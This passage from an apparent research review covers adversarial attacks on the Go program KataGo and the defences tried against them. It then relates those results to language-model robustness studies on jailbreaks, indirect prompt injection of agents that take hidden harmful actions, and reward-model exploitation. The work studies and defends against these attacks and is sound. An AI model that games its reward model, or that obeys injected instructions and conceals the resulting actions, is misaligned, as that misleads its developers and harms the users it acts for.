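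This new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. At 512 visits the victim is already superhuman against ordinary opponents, yet after nine rounds of defence it still made blunders that a novice would avoid and that an attacker could find with little compute. Extra search now prevented most losses. The undefended KataGo had lost 97% of its games to the original adversary at the same 4,096 visits, so the defence did help.

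The ninth adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so some rings survive deep search, and the 4% should not be read as safety at high visits. The fresh adversary's progress had stalled when the team stopped training it, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. Another adversary, which started from the finished original and opens its games by passing several times, did about as well as the fresh one, winning 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

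The adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than a victim using 512, so they might have won because they searched more. Tseng and colleagues tested this by reducing the adversaries' visits. At 64 visits per move, the gift adversary and the two adversaries trained separately against the final victim still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

| Network under attack | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as share of victim's |
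|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (undefended) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
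| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

Each adversary's compute figure includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from. The original attack is listed at 10% rather than the 14% Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The table leaves out the vision transformer. Its adversary took over four times as much compute to train as the transformer itself, mainly because the transformer had trained so briefly.

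### Who pays more

Over the nine rounds, the team used 282 GPU days to train victims and 5,114 to train adversaries, about 18 times as many. Blocking a known attack takes little compute. The second, third and fourth rounds of defence took 16, 10 and 8 GPU days.

A defender who trains this way needs computing power both to find the attacks and then to train against them. The team ran out of computing budget after nine rounds. An attacker needs only one ring that the defender missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage.

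The defences made attacks require more computation, but mainly at high visits. Against the nine-round victim, the fresh adversary passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after 500 GPU days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo. Extending the attack from 256 visits to 1,024 then took slightly more than four times the computation, and by 4,096 visits the attack had almost stopped working. A defended KataGo that uses a lot of search is better protected than KataGo was in 2022, but the protection is far from complete, since an adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

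### Proposed remedies

Since blocking known attacks takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of them might produce a fully robust program, but collecting that many would take a lot of compute. One suggestion is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activity directly instead of searching for a whole game in which the program fails. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another possible shortcut, a method called MADRID that looks for many different situations in which a player fails, without training an adversary. It should need much less compute than the Go attacks, but there seems to be no published test of it on KataGo. It also solves a slightly different problem, since finding a position that KataGo misjudges is easier than finding a way to steer a real game to that position.

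Other proposals would change how the program learns. A method called PSRO trains a program against a population of players, repeatedly adding a new player trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. DeepNash still learns by self-play, but with a learning rule designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. It has worked for Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go's. Only PSRO gives the program opponents other than itself, and even a population of strong Go programs could easily share the same blind spot, as current Go programs do. No one appears to have published a test of either method on a superhuman Go program.

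The closest test comes from language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacker model and a defender model against each other. The researchers then ran adaptive attacks on the finished defender. Compared with attacks on the original model, the success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for PAIR and from 48.8% to 10.0% for TAP, two methods that write readable prompts. For GCG, which doesn't produce readable text, it fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. The defence helped a lot, but it was weaker against unreadable attacks, which it hadn't focused on. The test was milder than the one in Go, where the team trained new adversaries at length against each finished defence.

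Changing the network's architecture has partly worked. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduced a Go network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 games with rings taken from the original research, the cyclic adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But these were known attacks, and KataGo's own defences had also done well against known attacks before new ones broke them.

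The last proposal is to let the victim keep learning while it is under attack. In every experiment described here, the adversary could train indefinitely against an opponent that never changed, and continued learning would remove that advantage. This might work for a Go server, but it can't protect a copy that an attacker has downloaded and can stop from updating.

### KataGo in late 2026

Wu has continued to add ring positions by hand. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview that seems to predate KataGo's switch to transformers, he said that KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem was still unsolved. He said that a person can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, whereas a network needs to see so many variations that some configuration will always be missing.

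KataGo's networks have changed a great deal since the published attacks. The project site records a larger type of network in May 2024 and a still larger one in April 2026. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. They added the first transformers to the main training run on 25 August and began moving self-play over to them. In September they reported that training problems were probably holding the new networks back and said they were working on fixes. By mid-November a transformer, kata1-tf3-b11c768, was the newest network and also the strongest of those with a reliable rating.

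No attack on these transformers appears to have been published. Their ratings don't measure robustness to attack, because they come only from games against other KataGo networks. The earlier vision transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that the new ones are robust, but that program was much weaker and had trained without any ring positions, while KataGo's training run has included them since 2022. A proper test would also take some engineering, because FAR AI's attacks run on a modified copy of an older KataGo. The team decided against attacking even the larger networks of May 2024 because of the work needed to update that copy.

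## What the attacks imply for trusting advanced AI

Losing a game of Go harms nobody, so the attacks matter outside Go only if they reveal something about AI systems in general. The researchers who developed them argue that they do.

### Is Go a favourable case?

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues extended the argument to defences, reasoning that if researchers can't make a program robust in a small, self-contained game that it plays far better than people, they will probably find it harder still in open-ended settings. Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive and a co-author of both studies, applied the argument to chatbots in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, republished from *Nature* in 2024. He said that if researchers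 couldn't solve the problem in Go, there was "little prospect" of soon fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get chatbots to give out harmful information.

In the same report, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT who was not on the team, called the results "some of the strongest evidence to date" that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who was also not on the team, said they raised a significant question about how to build real-world agents that people can trust.

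The argument depends on Go being an easy place to achieve robustness, and KataGo's skill is one of the better reasons to think it is. KataGo beats every human in ordinary play, so general weakness at the game can't explain its blunders, though weakness might explain the failures of the simulated robots that Gleave attacked earlier. In 2023 and 2024 both teams contrasted KataGo with language models, which were then below human level at many tasks. More systems now outperform people on average, so that contrast has weakened and the Go results have become more relevant.

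Go also gives both the attacker and the defender fewer options than a chatbot does. On each move, an attacker has at most 361 points to choose from, plus a pass, while someone attacking a chatbot can type anything. But a game lasts for hundreds of moves and the attacker chooses half of them, which gives the attacker many chances to steer the game. KataGo has to answer every move, with no filter in front of it and nobody checking its replies, while a company that runs a chatbot can block a request, ban a user or have a second model inspect the answer.

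Go's adversarial nature turned out to be the weakest reason to expect Go programs to be robust. Wang and colleagues expected ordinary performance in Go to predict worst-case performance, but KataGo had trained against a copy of itself with the same blind spot, so the training didn't protect it against attacks that exploited it.

All the victim programs also share a training method. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, FAR AI's 2023 post about the attacks, Gleave and four co-authors wrote that two teams had found different exploits in different programs, which they called strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. If so, the weakness may be specific to that approach and may not extend to language models, which learn very differently, mostly from text that people wrote. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be "unusually vulnerable"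 and suggest attacking strong programs in other games.

The concession seriously weakens the argument that if defences fail in Go, they will probably fail elsewhere. That argument assumes Go is easier to defend than other domains. If self-play makes Go programs unusually fragile, their failures predict little about other systems. The attacks still show that a system far above human level need not be robust, since one counterexample is enough, but they can't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

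The attacks also show that a good track record proves little. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. David Wu had noticed that it misjudged rings, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

### Is an exploitable program superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, argued that programs which strong amateurs can reliably beat don't deserve to be called superhuman. The post originally claimed that Go had been "unsolved". Commenters objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, which was never true of Go, and the writer changed the title.

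The writer was most surprised that KataGo had failed to learn the concepts of liberties and living and dead groups, which are among the first things a beginner learns. The writer had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors understood them, but KataGo had instead learned something similar that worked in almost every game. The writer thought KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training would remove, or so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The later defence experiments support the second, more worrying possibility, at least for rings, since each of nine rounds produced a new kind of ring.

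One commenter called the title misleading because a program had found the attack and people had then copied it. The program used 7 to 14% as much computation to find it as KataGo's own training had used. The commenter imagined training a program against a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, querying the simulator millions of times, and thought it "pretty borderline" whether a person using the result would have beaten Carlsen. Perhaps no human champion could withstand an attacker who had unlimited practice against a copy of them that couldn't adapt.

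Another participant replied that chess players already prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won. A player can't memorise a winning reply to every position, so the computer has to supply an idea that the player can understand and apply alone, as Pelrine did. This participant also doubted that millions of queries would produce a trick that a weak player could use against Carlsen. The queries would reveal flaws, but probably ones that only another top player could exploit. Nobody can run that experiment, but KataGo's losses are strange by comparison because the winning idea is simple and a beginner could have stopped it.

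An attacker doesn't always need a frozen copy of the target, either. Wang and colleagues point out that Pelrine beat the KGS bot without access to its weights or its network's output, and without many of its games to learn from. The researchers needed a copy of KataGo to discover the attack, but Pelrine then used the same attack against Leela Zero. Someone could therefore develop an attack on a public system and use it against a private one.

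The commenter had also argued that rings were mainly a problem for KataGo, because the adversary seldom beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. The commenter withdrew this point after Tony Wang replied that even the adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo revealed a flaw. A person who won that often against the world's top player, then rated 3828, would be rated about 3245 and rank in the world's top 250, but this adversary loses to weak amateurs.

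A human champion would also work out what had gone wrong after losing once or twice to the same trick, whereas the KGS bot lost 14 of its 15 games to Pelrine. This comparison is relevant even if it is unfair to KataGo, whose network can't change between games. Developers commonly release models with fixed weights, so real attackers often face a target that can't learn from its losses.

Gleave told *Nature* that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Either phrase fits the evidence better than "superhuman" alone. Zhang was wary of concluding that people will keep important cognitive advantages over AI for some time. He thought the main lesson was that people don't fully understand the systems they build.

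### When one AI judges another

The Go attacks required a team that wanted KataGo to lose. In their 2023 post, Gleave and his co-authors describe how similar flaws could be exploited without anyone intending it. Developers often train a language model by rewarding it for answers that score highly with a *reward model*, a second network that has learned from human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. If the reward model has blind spots, training can push the language model towards them, much as victim-play pushed the adversary towards rings. The language model would then earn high scores without doing what its developers wanted. FAR AI has proposed research into training methods that tolerate such flaws.

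In a reply to the post, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this was a serious problem. When the main model learns to exploit the reward model, people rate the bad answers poorly, and the developers use those ratings to correct the reward model. The main model will then find another flaw, so the developers need fresh ratings more often than they would with a robust reward model. In his view, this makes training less efficient, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve efficiency. He thought a similar argument applies to methods in which AI systems help people judge work too complex for them to assess alone.

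Gleave largely agreed about ordinary training with human ratings. At worst, he wrote, the model would move from one exploit to the next and end up useless but probably not dangerous. But he thought the inefficiency could be severe, because a fragile judge might make the number of ratings needed grow exponentially rather than linearly. He disagreed more strongly about work that people can't assess, because Greenblatt's remedy relies on a person recognising the bad answer. Gleave allowed that a judge might learn to answer "I don't know" when faced with an exploit, which could be easier than resisting every exploit, though still hard.

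The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go resemble the cycle that Greenblatt describes, and they provide some evidence for each side. Every correction took few resources and worked against the known attack, but new attacks kept succeeding. Correcting exploits was also easier than it would be with human raters, because the rules of Go determine who won, so every exploit was automatically and correctly labelled. On the other hand, the adversary was trained only to win, whereas developers usually penalise a language model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which limits how thoroughly training can search for flaws in the model's judge.

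Larger judges aren't reliably safer. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports tests of three reward models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The 3-billion-weight model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack succeeded more often as the models got bigger.

### Model size and training against attacks

Experiments can test whether language models follow the pattern seen in Go. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study largely from FAR AI, reports attacks on Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests used simple classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right beforehand, so ordinary mistakes didn't count.

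Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. In a separate test of whether Qwen2.5 chat models would refuse harmful requests, the larger ones were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training those models had already received.

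On several tasks, five rounds of training on attacked examples cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. They were also more robust when the attack text appeared in a slightly different place than in training. No model reliably resisted attack text at the very start of the input, so this defence, like KataGo's ring training, protected best against attacks similar to those it was trained on.

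Howe and colleagues also compared how the two sides' costs grow. Let D be the computation spent on defensive training and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{s},$$

with s below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled D would force the attacker to spend only about 41% more. That agrees with Go, where attackers also had the advantage. But the balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually cost more than defending it. The Go experiments offer no comparable trend, because Tseng and colleagues didn't repeat their defences across a range of network sizes.

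### Thinking time

Language models can also use more computation on an answer by reasoning for longer, which is the nearest equivalent to giving KataGo more visits. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI varied the thinking time of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a misleading message inserted, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models thought for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hostile instructions.

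Requests for harmful information were an exception, because an automated attacker needed only a few attempts to succeed however long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since a reworded request may no longer clearly break the rules. This ambiguity does not arise in Go, where KataGo's ring of stones is either captured or not.

The team also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without telling them which level they faced. The team then collected 20 successful prompts from each level and tried each prompt at the other four levels.

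| Thinking level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

More thinking, like KataGo's search, helped but did not make the system safe. It roughly doubled the work an attacker had to do, though with only 20 successes per level, the middle three levels are too close to rank.

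How much extra thinking helps depends on the model and the attacker. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps most when models are already fairly robust. The Go results are consistent with this. Extra search protected the KataGo produced by the nine-round defence against a newly trained adversary much better than it had protected the undefended version. Tong Wu, Chong Xiang and colleagues found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) that extra thinking helps smaller open models too. But when attackers could read the reasoning, longer thinking consistently made the models less robust.

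### Frontier models in 2026

The largest recent test covers *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers, in 41 scenarios. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't.

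Attacks on the language models succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. They worked on every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability and robustness were only weakly related, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable despite being the easiest to attack. It was also one of only three models that ran with thinking switched on, so thinking time didn't outweigh the other differences between models. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families, much as the ring attack works on Go programs from different developers.

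An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed if the attacker keeps trying. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 recorded no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

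Newer models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives results for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's July 2026 system card. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true success rate of about 2%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

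These figures count against Gleave's 2024 prediction, at least if prompt injection is similar enough to the jailbreaks he had in mind. Developers have made substantial progress in defending language models, while the ring problem in Go remains unsolved. But a test that stops after 15 attempts is much milder than the tests used on KataGo. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with one of the new rings, so he would have had no successes in a 15-attempt test, even though a trained adversary won most of its games against that network at 4,096 visits.
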